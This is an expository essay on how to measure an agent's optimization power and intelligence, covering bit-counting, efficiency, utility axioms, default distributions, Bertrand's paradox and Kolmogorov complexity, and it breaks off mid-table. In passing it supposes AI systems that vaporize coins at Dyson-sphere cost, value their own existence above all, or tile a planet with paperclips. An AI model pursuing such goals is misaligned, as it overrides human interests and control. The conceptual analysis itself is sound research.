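An agent's score can rise merely because more inferior outcomes become possible. Suppose a machine prints a number, prefers small numbers, and prints 0. If it can print up to ten digits and every number is equally likely by default, it scores 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty digits, it scores 66 bits, though the decision is just as easy.

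Shane Legg, of Legg and Hutter, made a related objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if nothing in the space indicates where it is. Another reader thought one could translate hard spaces into easy ones and then compare the sizes of the targets. Legg replied that such a translation is always available, because one can sort the outcomes by desirability and pick the first, but doing the sorting would already require solving the problem.

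A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave an example in which the easier of two tasks scores more bits. The first task is to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. The second task is to write ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song. This is much harder, but it scores fewer bits because vastly more sequences qualify.

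Yudkowsky answered that writing identical digits seems easy only because people immediately see the short program that produces them. For someone who could only submit random sequences and learn whether they passed, it would be harder than writing a song. He preferred to start with a simple notion of optimization and build the human sense of what is impressive from it. This position is consistent, but it means that optimization power measures difficulty for a random guesser, and hardly any agent of interest guesses at random.

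### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky did not claim that bits alone measure intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two requirements.

"Cross-domain" means that the agent must succeed at many kinds of task. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can learn to do both by watching them. Deep Blue played chess very well but could do nothing else. This requirement also resolves part of the password case, because the password opens one account and doesn't help with crosswords or carpentry. The money in the account is a harder case because it helps with almost everything.

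The word "efficient" is supposed to account for the money. *Optimization* recommends measuring optimization power and then dividing by the resources used. By this standard evolution is stupid. It produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot do, but it used vastly more time and material than engineers use. Yudkowsky told a reader that someone who loses their limbs becomes less powerful, but must be very intelligent if they can still make the world the way they want it. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* also allows another divisor, the amount of optimization that went into making the system.

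Dividing bits by resources gives odd results because bits are logarithmic. An agent that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best one will typically have about 10 bits after a thousand tries and about 20 after a million. Its bits per try fall from a hundredth to a fifty-thousandth, though its method hasn't changed. An agent could therefore raise its measured intelligence by stopping early. The coin-vaporizing AI scores even lower, because it uses the resources of a Dyson sphere to achieve less than one bit.

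Dividing by time is no better. Under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), Richard Kennaway rejected bits per second because the result would be proportional to clock speed, and "you can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it ...".

What counts as a resource is also unclear. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed that something is a resource only if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another. Under this definition, whether something is a resource depends on what the agent ultimately wants. It also makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues all its goals together, because there is no other goal to save resources for.

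Energy is also hard to count objectively, because the energy in a lump of uranium is useful only to someone who can build a reactor. If we count only the energy an agent can use, we have to know what it is clever enough to do before we can measure how clever it is. If we count all the energy within reach, we have to rate Stone Age people who lived above uranium deposits as very wasteful.

Leaving resources out of the measure seems to reward brute force. Tim Tyler objected in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's post that if time and resources are ignored, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. The argument resumed in 2012 under *How to measure optimisation power*, where one participant saw no point in a measure of power that gave the top score to a mindless procedure. His opponent replied that the formula scores the outcome an agent actually achieves, so an AI scores zero if it is still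 searching after a year and someone then smashes it for having produced nothing.

The numbers support this reply. A program that tries a million passwords a second will find one among 2^40 within 13 days and score 40 bits. Finding one among 2^80 could take it 38 billion years, so with a one-year deadline it would almost certainly score nothing. The critic largely conceded the point but insisted that somebody has to specify the deadline.

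Others put the limits into the definition of intelligence itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in achieving goals. Legg and Hutter consider such clauses superfluous or wrong, and would side with the reply about the smashed AI. A slow agent already achieves less in an environment with deadlines and rivals, so dividing by time would penalise it twice.

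Their argument works for any resource whose use the environment penalises, such as time. It doesn't work for the king's army, which gives him an advantage without a penalty. The simplest fix is to give every agent the same starting position, much as intelligence tests give everyone the same time and no calculator. Computer Go contests, by contrast, have let entrants bring their own hardware, since the aim is to win. Equal starting positions avoid the division, but someone must again choose the settings, because some agents do better from a rich starting position and others from a poor one.

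### How much better

Optimization power depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so if the value of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, an agent that achieves it still gets 3 bits. The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* raises the reverse concern, an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. According to the post, such an AI is nothing to fear. One reply was that the small improvement may be due to the problem itself. If values run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99, even another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01.

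*Optimization* suggests scoring plans when outcomes are uncertain. If we use a utility function instead of a ranking, we can calculate the expected utility of the agent's plan and ask how many of the possible plans would do at least as well. But the result depends on the assessor's probabilities, and an agent with better information may choose a plan that looks mediocre to the assessor. The main sign of this would be that the agent keeps doing better than the assessor predicted.

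Another idea is to replace shares of probability with shares of utility. This method measures each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upwards, then finds what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With utilities of 0 to 7 for the eight outcomes, X7 supplies 7 of a total of 28, which is a quarter, or 2 bits. But adding an impossible outcome to the list can change the score. If the list also includes a catastrophe with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero, the other eight outcomes each have a utility of about a million when measured from it. X7 then supplies almost exactly an eighth of the total, and its score rises to 3 bits.

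Percentage improvement in expected utility fails as a measure for a simpler reason. It changes when we add a constant to every utility, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. Going from the default average of 3.5 to a guaranteed 7 is a gain of 100 per cent, but if we add 7 to every utility, the same achievement is a gain of 33 per cent.

We can search more systematically by first listing what a good score should do. Let p be the default distribution over outcomes and q the distribution that results from the agent's action. Six conditions look reasonable:

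1. Small changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same under q as under p.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If the agent picks between two actions at random, its score is the correspondingly weighted average of their scores.

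Together, these conditions leave nothing but a rescaled expected utility. By condition 6, the score is an average under q of some value v(x) attached to each outcome x. By condition 5, v ranks all gambles exactly as the utility function u does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two functions can agree on every gamble only if they differ in nothing but scale and zero point, so v = a × u + b, with a positive. Condition 4 determines b. The score is therefore

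a × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p).

Only the factor a is still undetermined. It may depend on p and u but not on the action, and it must shrink when all the utilities are scaled up. If a is one divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities, getting X7 for certain scores 0.5. If a is one divided by the standard deviation of utility under the default, it scores 1.5. The choice matters for comparisons between tasks, or between agents with different goals. On any single task, the new measure ranks actions by expected utility whatever a is, so it adds nothing there.

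Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over q, meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 but not the others. It can give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. For example, take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A safe action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A risky action that gives an even chance of the best or the worst outcome has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

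This is a fault if we are grading decisions, since nobody can choose sensibly between gambles using only a ranking. It matters less for a process such as natural selection, which never compares gambles.

Conditions 4 and 5 are open to dispute because they give credit for how desirable a result is but not for how difficult it was to achieve. Suppose someone who wants only money gets away with an armed robbery, but earns less than a dull job would have paid. By condition 5, taking the job would have been the greater feat of optimization. The job was the better choice, but it is strange to say that taking it would have shown more skill.

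The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a score that keeps the first five conditions and gives up the sixth. It requires a way to measure how far an action disturbs the world, regardless of anybody's goals. One such measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions:

D(p‖p′) = sum over x of p(x) × log2(p(x) / p′(x))

D(p‖p′) is zero if the distributions are the same, and large if outcomes that are common under p are improbable under p′. Garrabrant's score is the smallest D(p‖p′) among all distributions p′ with at least as much expected utility as q, so the agent gets no credit for changing the distribution more than necessary to reach that utility. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest change that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

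Suppose success has a default probability of 50 per cent and an action raises it to 90 per cent. With only two outcomes, no smaller disturbance would do as well, and the formula gives 0.74 bits. Doing nothing scores 0. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to act succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Condition 6 would give it the average of the scores for acting and doing nothing, 0.37 bits, but Garrabrant's score for 70 per cent is 0.13.

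Giving up condition 6 makes optimization power harder to measure in practice. Yudkowsky's formula can score a single chess game from its result, while Garrabrant's requires the probabilities of all the results the player might have achieved, which usually means watching many games.

In return, his score distinguishes degrees of certainty. By Yudkowsky's measure, an AI that prevents heads with a probability of 99.9 per cent and one that does so with a probability of 99.9999 per cent both average just under 1 bit. By Garrabrant's, they score about 4 and 9 bits, so the coin-vaporizing AI's precautions raise its score. If the AI could make heads strictly impossible, its score would be infinite. Swapping p and p′ in the divergence would reduce that score to 1 bit.

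## The default distribution: what would have happened without the agent

Every score so far depends on a default distribution, and the examples assumed one with eight equally likely outcomes. For a real agent, we have to supply the probabilities ourselves. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes two ways. We can count the possible outcomes and treat them as equally likely, or we can ask how probable each outcome would be "in the absence of optimization". Yudkowsky doesn't separate the two, but they can give very different numbers.

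### Counting outcomes

The machine that prints 0 shows how counting can go wrong. Its score doubled from 33 bits to 66 when it could print twenty digits instead of ten, because the default made every number equally likely. Suppose the default instead picks a length at random and then a number of that length. The probability of a 0 is then 1/10 × 1/10 on the ten-digit printer, which gives 6.6 bits, and 1/20 × 1/10 on the twenty-digit printer, which gives 7.6. This second default nearly removes the reward for a bigger printer, but neither default is uniquely fair.

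A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that compares several scores of this kind, made a similar point with a joking example. If the list of outcomes contains one in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break, each in a different way, then anything that prefers the first outcome gets a huge score by doing nothing.

With continuous quantities, even a fixed list of outcomes doesn't determine their probabilities. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this in the 1880s with a puzzle about chords, which are straight lines joining two points on a circle. He asked how likely a chord drawn at random is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

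Suppose a chord of a circle counts as long if it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. If we join two random points on the circle, the chord is long when the second point falls on the third of the circle farthest from the first, so the probability is 1/3. If we instead choose the chord's distance from the centre uniformly between zero and the radius, the chord is long when that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2. If we choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, the chord is long when the point falls in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4. An agent that wants a long chord and draws one scores 1.6, 1 or 2 bits depending on which default we use, though all three could be described as "all chords are equally likely".

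All three answers use the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to cases we have no reason to distinguish. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) shows that, for Bertrand's chord, the principle requires only that turning the circle make no difference, which is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to get a single answer by requiring more symmetry. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so he argued that moving or enlarging the circle should make no difference either, and he arrived at 1/2. But *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derived all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries. Jaynes had imagined choosing the chord by throwing straws, and other procedures give other answers.

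We could also average over every possible way of throwing the stick. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, proves that such an average always gives 1/2 for the stick if we treat stretches of equal length alike. He also proves that no probability distribution stays the same both when we rearrange equal stretches and when we change the stretches' lengths arbitrarily. Averaging doesn't determine what counts as equal, so we need a physical model of the stick or the pebbles to decide that.

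Cufaro Petroni (2018), in *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain*, traces the paradox to uncountably infinite sets and notes that it does not arise for finite sets. A finite list of outcomes does have only one equal weighting, but we still have to choose the list. If the only outcomes for a robot that tidies a room are "tidy" and "untidy", it scores 1 bit. If we instead count the arrangements of twenty objects, each with fifty possible places and one correct place, it scores 113 bits for the same work.

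If we list outcomes as physical microstates, which specify the position and motion of every particle, a kitchen freezer outscores any person. UMSL's *Thermodynamic Possibility Puzzlers*, a physics page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, says that a freezer in a 295 K room can remove up to 9.9 joules of heat from its 268 K interior for each joule of electricity. Dividing 9.9 by 268 gives the interior's loss of entropy, about 0.037 joules per kelvin. One bit of entropy is about 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so the number of microstates available to the interior shrinks by a factor of about 2 to the power 4 × 10^21. If we credit the freezer with a preference for cold, it scores about 4 × 10^21 bits for one joule of electricity, more than a hundred billion billion winning lottery tickets would score.

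### With and without the robot

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces counting with a counterfactual. Its default distribution is what we would expect to happen if the agent did not act, or took some standard action. For the robot, we ask how likely the room is to be tidy if nobody puts the robot in it. In an example from the comments, the owner is almost sure the room would stay untidy, so she gives "tidy" a probability of 1/2048. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, however finely we describe the positions of the socks. The many outcomes that violate the laws of physics also stop mattering, because they have almost no probability by default.

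The freezer is a harder case. If random molecular motion were the only other way for its interior to get cold, the default probability would still be extremely small. But in a real kitchen, somebody might have put a bag of ice in the box. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the freezer scores about 10 bits. Ordinary causes like this are usually far more likely than molecular ones, so the score depends on whether we include them.

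Garrett Baker, another commenter on the post, objected that these probabilities describe the observer and not the world. The more someone knows about an agent, the less its success surprises them, so nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He thought this was as odd as defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts what we see.

This objection confuses two kinds of surprise. The 11 bits measure how unlikely a tidy room would be without the robot, not how much the owner doubts that the robot works. The owner may know its program by heart and still believe that the room would have stayed untidy without it. Learning more can also raise the score. If the owner learns that the chance of a tidy room without the robot is one in a million, the score rises to about 20 bits.

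Baker's supporters could still say that the robot is in the room, while what would have happened without it is only imagined. The reply in the comments was to run a controlled experiment, recording what happens in the messy room with the robot, then setting up the room the same way and recording what happens without it.

I would be expensive to get 11 bits out of such an experiment.

If the true default probability is 1/2048, there is still a 37 per cent chance that 2,048 runs without the robot will produce no tidy room. That result would support a score of at least 9.4 bits with 95 per cent confidence, but it would set no upper limit on the score.

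"The same way" also depends on the experimenters' decision about what may vary between runs. If they could reproduce the room atom for atom, every run without the robot might end identically, and the default probability would be 0 or 1. A frequency of 1/2048 arises only because something does vary, such as the weather or the visitors. The experimenters can write their decision down, and a stranger can follow it, without either knowing what intelligence is. The default is then a frequency under a stated procedure, rather than a private opinion or a plain fact about the robot.

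Another commenter thought that finding the right default was "the entire problem". It is harder to get a taco in a desert than in Berkeley, so a good default should make tacos less likely in the desert. Removing the diner doesn't achieve this, because an absent diner rarely gets a taco in either place. Berkeley looks easier only if we replace the diner with somebody else, perhaps a person who wanders at random or one of ordinary competence. The printer example has the same problem, because the printer prints nothing if nobody chooses a number. We can't determine by experiment which replacement to use, although we can measure how a given one performs.

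### Armstrong's problem of matching worlds

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, raised a difficulty in 2012 that concerns the outcomes themselves:

1. Optimization power compares what happened with the agent to what could have happened without it.
2. An outcome is a complete state of the world, so it includes whether the agent exists.
3. No outcome with the agent is therefore identical to any outcome without it. A tidy room with a robot in the corner has a default probability of zero, because the default worlds contain no robot.
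4. To compare the two sets of worlds, we have to say which are the same "apart from" the agent.
5. The definition doesn't tell us how to do this, and some of the worlds to be matched can't occur. An untidy room without the robot has no real counterpart if the robot always tidies up.

Armstrong concluded that we need some coarse-graining, a description that leaves out enough detail for worlds with and without the agent to count as the same.

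The fourth step is stronger than the formula requires. Optimization power depends on the default probability of an outcome *at least as good as* the one achieved, and two worlds can be equally good without being the same. If the robot's preferences concern only the floor, they rank rooms with and without robots on a single scale, so there is no need to match each room with a robot to one without.

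The argument does succeed against agents that care about themselves. Suppose an agent wants above all to exist, so that it ranks every world without it below every world with it. The default probability of doing as well is then zero, and the agent scores infinitely many bits just by existing. To get a sensible number, we have to leave the agent's own existence out of the comparison, and someone has to decide which features of the world to leave out with it.

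That is a free choice rather than strict circularity, since we can photograph the floor twice and compare the pictures without a concept of intelligence. An experiment avoids Armstrong's problem whenever it can use the same checklist with and without the agent, which it can't do if the goal refers to the agent or if the agent has changed so much that the checklist no longer applies. For example, we couldn't sensibly compare tidy floors between our world and one in which humans never evolved.

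### Demski's agency detector

Abram Demski's argument concerns the act of removing the agent. Demski (2023), in *Meaning and Agency*, takes up Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts the destination. Demski's argument runs as follows:

1. The default should describe the journey without the friend's skill at reaching the airport.
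2. The visitor's actual beliefs already include that skill. He expects to arrive whichever way the car turns, so a default based on those beliefs would give the friend almost no credit. If he is 95 per cent sure of arriving, arrival scores 0.07 bits.
3. The visitor therefore has to forget the friend's skill while keeping everything else he knows about roads and cars.
4. To forget it selectively, he has to know which part of his picture of the world is the agent.
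5. A general procedure for doing this would probably need an "agency detector".

Demski suspects that the last step holds but does not prove it. He concludes that we can use the measure to check an agent we have already found, but not to find one.

If we use high optimization power to *define* what an agent is, but can calculate it only after identifying the agent, the definition is strictly circular. The measure is not circular if we only want to know how much a particular robot achieves, because we can identify the robot by its serial number and remove it from the room without first deciding whether it is an agent.

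Extending this into a general detector, by removing each object in turn and seeing what changes, would pick out everything the result depends on. The AI researcher Daniel Filan gave the example of a man who works to make money. Without his liver he would earn nothing, so the test would give his liver a high score for making money. To exclude the liver, we would need to distinguish steering towards a result from being necessary for it, which is roughly what the detector was meant to do.

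If we replace the agent, we also have to choose what replaces it. Suppose the route has ten intersections with three options at each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport. The friend scores almost 16 bits against random turning, but only 0.15 bits against a typical local driver who gets there nine times in ten. If nobody drives, the car never arrives, and the score has no upper limit. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that people tend to judge machines against something like the typical driver. They give no credit for solutions that any human would find obvious, so a program that falls short of those solutions looks stupid to them, even if it does far better than chance.

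A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* didn't find the deletion strange, since people often ask what a typical person would have done in a friend's place and get useful answers. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that it had a satisfying mathematical account that didn't already contain an agent detector.

Demski proposes a test that avoids deletion. Roughly, Alice regards Bob as an agent pursuing some goal if, on learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice herself in pursuit of that goal. The baseline is Alice's actual beliefs, so she doesn't have to forget anything. But an expert chess player would reject a beginner's moves and so fail to recognise the beginner as an agent. Demski therefore suggests also judging from weaker points of view, with less time and computing power, but this requires choosing how weak they should be.

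The test also gives a yes or no rather than a number. Demski hoped to rank agents by whose choice Alice would follow after hearing both, but a commenter showed that this ranking can fail. Suppose Y guesses a hidden coin correctly three times in four, Z guesses correctly 99 times in 100, and X reveals only whether Z is wrong. Alice follows Z over Y, and she follows Y over X because X alone gives her no information about the coin. But she doesn't always follow Z over X, because X tells her when Z is wrong and she should guess the opposite.

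### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, uses neither a default distribution nor a separate agent. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way.

One of his examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were changed mid-run. Builders in a sealed chamber with food, bricks and a blueprint also form an optimizing system, because they rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit if something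 pushes it off course.

This approach handles some awkward cases well. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small part of the room, but it is not an optimizer under Flint's definition, because the target set and the basin are the same and a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to return. Flint rejects the question about the liver because the man and the economy around him form an optimizing system, and asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Demski agrees that Flint doesn't need an artificial baseline with the agent removed.

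The definition still depends on which configurations belong to the target set. *Draft introduction to optimization* describes a related problem for any definition based on an ordering of states, since one can declare whatever path a system followed to be the ordering. Flint's requirement that a system reach its target despite disturbances excludes the crudest versions of this. If balls are rolling around a billiard table and someone moves one of them, they come to rest in different places, so their original resting places were not a target. Flint concludes that the table is not an optimizing system.

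But suppose the target set contains every configuration in which all the balls on a billiard table are at rest. The balls come to rest however often someone moves them, and states without motion are a tiny part of all the table's possible states. Flint can't object that the final positions vary, because he counts a tree as an optimizing system although its final shape depends on which branches someone cuts off. So the table counts as an optimizing system if we describe the balls' speeds as well as their positions, but not if we describe only their positions. *Defining optimization* accepts that most definitions will include such simple systems, and calls them boring optimization.

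Calling the target set "small" raises the problem of counting again. We can say without any measure that the target set lies inside the basin, but a target that omits a single state of the basin would also meet that condition. Any stricter condition needs a way to compare sizes. Flint points out that grown trees are a minute fraction of all the ways to arrange the same atoms, most of which are a uniform haze. But his definition compares the target with the basin, which contains only arrangements with a living tree or seed.

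Flint's definition of an optimizing system excludes everything if we compare states microstate by microstate. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different microstates of a closed system never turn into the same one. Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that a closed system as a whole therefore can't converge. If a million starting microstates all lead to a finished house, they must end in a million different microstates. The bricks can converge because differences between the starting states survive elsewhere, for example in the warmth of the air. So Flint's builders form an optimizing system only if we describe the bricks and ignore the air, which is the same kind of coarse-graining that Armstrong asked for.

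Flint also says little about how much a particular agent contributes. He compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot that wants it at the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, so the second system withstands more disturbances. This comparison shows well what the robot adds, but it is again an experiment with and without the robot. Quantifying the difference would require deciding how much weight to give a barrier compared with, say, a gust of wind. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* doubts that there is any single intuitive measure of robustness, because a system can be disturbed in so many ways.

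A reviewer of Flint's essay complained that it leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, whereas a ball rolls downhill in its one valley. Flint set out to define optimization, not intelligence, so this doesn't refute him, but it does mean that his definition can't replace the requirement that an agent succeed in a wide range of environments.

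### When to look

Flint concedes that no system stays in its target set forever. The sealed chamber's power runs out, the house crumbles, and in the end only a uniform gas remains. He suggests asking whether a system tends towards its target up to some time T, but someone then has to choose T.

Optimization power has the same gap, and T affects both the outcome with the agent and the default distribution. Without the robot, the room may have one chance in 2,048 of being tidy an hour from now. If guests are due on Saturday and the owner always cleans before guests arrive, the chance of a tidy room on Saturday may be nine in ten even without the robot. A robot that keeps the room tidy all week therefore scores 11 bits after the first hour and 0.15 bits on Saturday.

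Looking at the whole period doesn't remove the choice. If we only have a ranking of states, we can't average over time, because we don't know how much better one state is than another. We can still compare the best, worst or middle state of each period, but these comparisons may favour different agents. Suppose three robots work for five hours, and we rank the room each hour from 1 (filthy) to 5 (spotless).

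| Robot | State of the room, hour by hour | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Robot A has the best peak, B never lets the room get very dirty, and C has the best middle value. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that an ordering shows whether a system is moving upwards, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually takes something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function. With a default distribution for each hour, we could convert every state into bits and add up the bits. That would amount to maximising a reward, and over an unlimited period we would also need a discount rate to keep the total finite.

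Sometimes the goal determines when to measure the outcome. A chess game has an end, and an owner may want the room tidy by six o'clock. If the goal has no deadline, someone has to choose a time. A simplicity prior, which makes simpler outcomes more probable, could provide a default distribution without an experiment, but someone would still have to choose the time at which to describe the outcome.

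## Complexity of world-states as the yardstick

A simplicity prior gives an outcome a default weight of about 2^(-K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Complexity replaces counting as the source of default probabilities, but the agent still has to get something it prefers. Other writers treat a change in complexity as the achievement itself. In their view, an agent shows intelligence by making the world simpler or more complicated, and we can judge this without knowing what the agent wanted.

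The same act can score low when measured by how improbable its result was under a simplicity prior and high when measured by how simple the result is, though people often confuse the two measures. Suppose an agent wants a long row of zeros and produces one. It scores few bits on the first measure because the prior already made zeros likely, but it scores high on the second because the row is about as simple as a row can be.

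### Ten million digits

Counting gave 9,999,999 bits for writing ten million identical digits, either all 0s or all 1s, and fewer for a pleasant song of the same length. A simplicity prior can reverse this order. Suppose the machine is already given the number of digits to write, and the shortest programs for writing all 0s and all 1s are each 20 bits long. Each string then has a weight of 2^(-20), so the two together have a weight of 2^(-19), and writing either one scores about 19 bits.

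The song is harder to score, because every string that would please as much adds to the default probability. Ten million digits hold 78 seconds of music at the common rate of 128,000 bits per second. If a 20,000-bit program could compose a plain but pleasant tune of that length, the combined probability of all such songs would be at least 2^(-20,000), so a song no better than that one could score at most 20,000 bits. The true score may be lower, depending on how many other short programs produce pleasant songs. Unless pleasant music is extraordinarily easy to program, the song now scores higher than the row of zeros, as most people would expect.

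A simplicity prior also fits the way people give credit. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that someone who sees that an obvious program produced many solutions is no more impressed by all of them together than by the work of writing the program. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, although the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Under a simplicity prior, a thousand solved puzzles likewise score little more than the program that solves them.

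K measures only a program's length, not the work of finding the program or the time it takes to run. Suppose a known cipher generated a stream of ten million digits from a secret 128-bit key, and a codebreaker who has the first thousand digits wants the rest. If the cipher takes 2,000 bits to describe, the cipher and key together make a program of about 2,100 bits for the whole stream. Breaking the cipher therefore scores at most about that much, which could be a tenth of the song's score. But trying every key could take ten billion billion years, even at a trillion keys a second.

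The problem is general. Suppose a goal can be stated as a c-bit test that checks whether a string meets it. A program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one that passes is hardly longer than c bits. The solutions therefore have a combined weight of at least about 2^(-c), so no agent can score much more than c bits, however hard the goal is to achieve.

### A prior over policies

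In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a version that puts the simplicity prior on policies, which are rules for choosing actions. He compares the system with a *quantilizer*, an imaginary agent that picks a policy at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution, in this case the simplicity prior. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer does roughly as well as someone who tries ten policies and keeps the best. To score a system, we find the largest q at which the quantilizer still does at least as well as the system. The system's optimization power is minus log2 of that q, so a system that matches a random pick from the best 1,024th scores 10 bits. Because the prior favors simple policies, a goal requires more optimization power if only complicated policies can achieve it.

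He wanted to know whether an AI was better at pursuing some goals than others, for example at making money for a company than at improving the world. A percentile lets us compare performance on an easy goal with performance on a hard one. The method also deals with the lottery winner, because buying one ticket is a simple policy that does badly on average.

The measure doesn't account for running time. A short policy can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the best. If the rules and the search take 10,000 bits to write down, that policy alone has a weight of 2^(-10,000), so no chess player can score more than 10,000 bits. No computer could finish the search, yet a grandmaster's score is no higher for playing well in five minutes.

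A commenter gave a stranger example of the difference between simple and easy. If somebody in a very simple universe wrote down a policy in a prominent place, a short program could simulate the universe and read the policy. The policy would then count as simple even if it filled trillions of pages. Another commenter noted that even a method that works equally well for every goal must contain a description of the goal, so its score would vary with the length of that description. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this.

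### Making the world simpler

Garrett Baker objected that default probabilities describe the observer and not the world. Alex Altair offered Kolmogorov complexity (K) as an answer in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. An ice cube has a lower K than the same amount of liquid water, and Altair considers this a fact about the world. He suggested that optimization is objectively taking place whenever the K of a system's state falls, though he was still working through the mathematics.

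His fuller argument, in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, starts with a coin that lands heads twenty times in a row. A fair coin does this about once in a million attempts, as often as it produces any other particular sequence of twenty flips. People still suspect a trick, because "always heads" is a simple hypothesis. If one coin in a thousand always lands heads, then after twenty heads the trick coin is about a thousand times as likely as the fair one. A coin could also be rigged to produce a particular irregular sequence, but there are about a million such sequences, so each rigged coin starts out with a tiny probability, and seeing its sequence makes rigging no more likely overall.

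Weighting hypotheses by program length extends this reasoning to every computable pattern, including the binary digits of pi, which hardly anyone would recognise at a glance. Altair infers that a state with a short description probably came about through some mechanism rather than by chance. *Draft: Inferring minimizers* calls this an argument by analogy and raises the question of how it carries over to systems that change over time.

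Part of the answer is a simple inequality. Suppose a system has 2^n possible states and an agent's target contains one in 2^k of them. We can identify any state in the target by describing the target and then giving the state's position in a list of its 2^(n−k) members. So, apart from a small constant,

K(state) ≤ K(target) + n − k.

A starting state picked at random almost always has a K close to n, so hitting a target worth k bits of optimization power lowers K by at least about k − K(target). If the goal is short and the system starts out disordered, K falls by at least roughly Yudkowsky's score. Altair also gives a reason to expect short goals. An optimizer that stores its goal is only one part of the system, so the goal must be much smaller than a description of the whole state.

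The tidying robot shows why the length of the goal matters. With twenty objects and fifty places for each, it scored 113 bits by counting. If its owner chose each object's place on a whim, describing the tidy room also takes about 113 bits, so tidying doesn't lower K at all. If another owner wants everything in the cupboard, tidying lowers K almost to zero, though both owners may be equally pleased with their robots.

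The K of the world as a whole can hardly change. *Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that no closed system can increase its own K unless it contains a source of true randomness. A program can compute the system's later state from its initial state, the laws of physics and the elapsed time. K can therefore rise only by the number of bits needed to write down the laws and the time, and even the age of the universe in the smallest units physicists use takes only about 200 bits. Since the basic laws are reversible, K can't fall by more than that either.

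Altair's suggestion therefore has to apply to a part of the world, which someone has to choose. A part can have a far higher K than the whole. Yudkowsky supposes that a program for the universe might need only 500 bits, the length of its laws. A program for Earth alone would also have to specify Earth's location, which he compares to giving directions to a grain of sand.

### Building complexity, and five hard cases

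The opposite idea, that intelligence makes things more complicated, is probably more familiar. In *A New Kind of Science*, the scientist Stephen Wolfram describes the traditional intuition that complicated things must have complicated origins, which led people to attribute intricate natural forms to a deity. He argues that very simple rules can produce great complexity. He also observes that human artefacts usually look simpler than natural objects, because people need to foresee what their creations will do.

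If K measures complexity, the fastest way to increase it is to act at random. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner's biology, its K is no greater than the length of that program. A few million random changes to the simulation would raise K sharply, but changes that followed a simple plan would not, because a description could state the plan instead of listing the changes.

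Five cases put both ideas to the test.

| Case | Change in K | Does it take intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A pond freezes | Falls by about 10^26 bits per kilogram | No |
| An AI tiles a planet with paperclips | Falls, if we describe objects and not atoms | A great deal |
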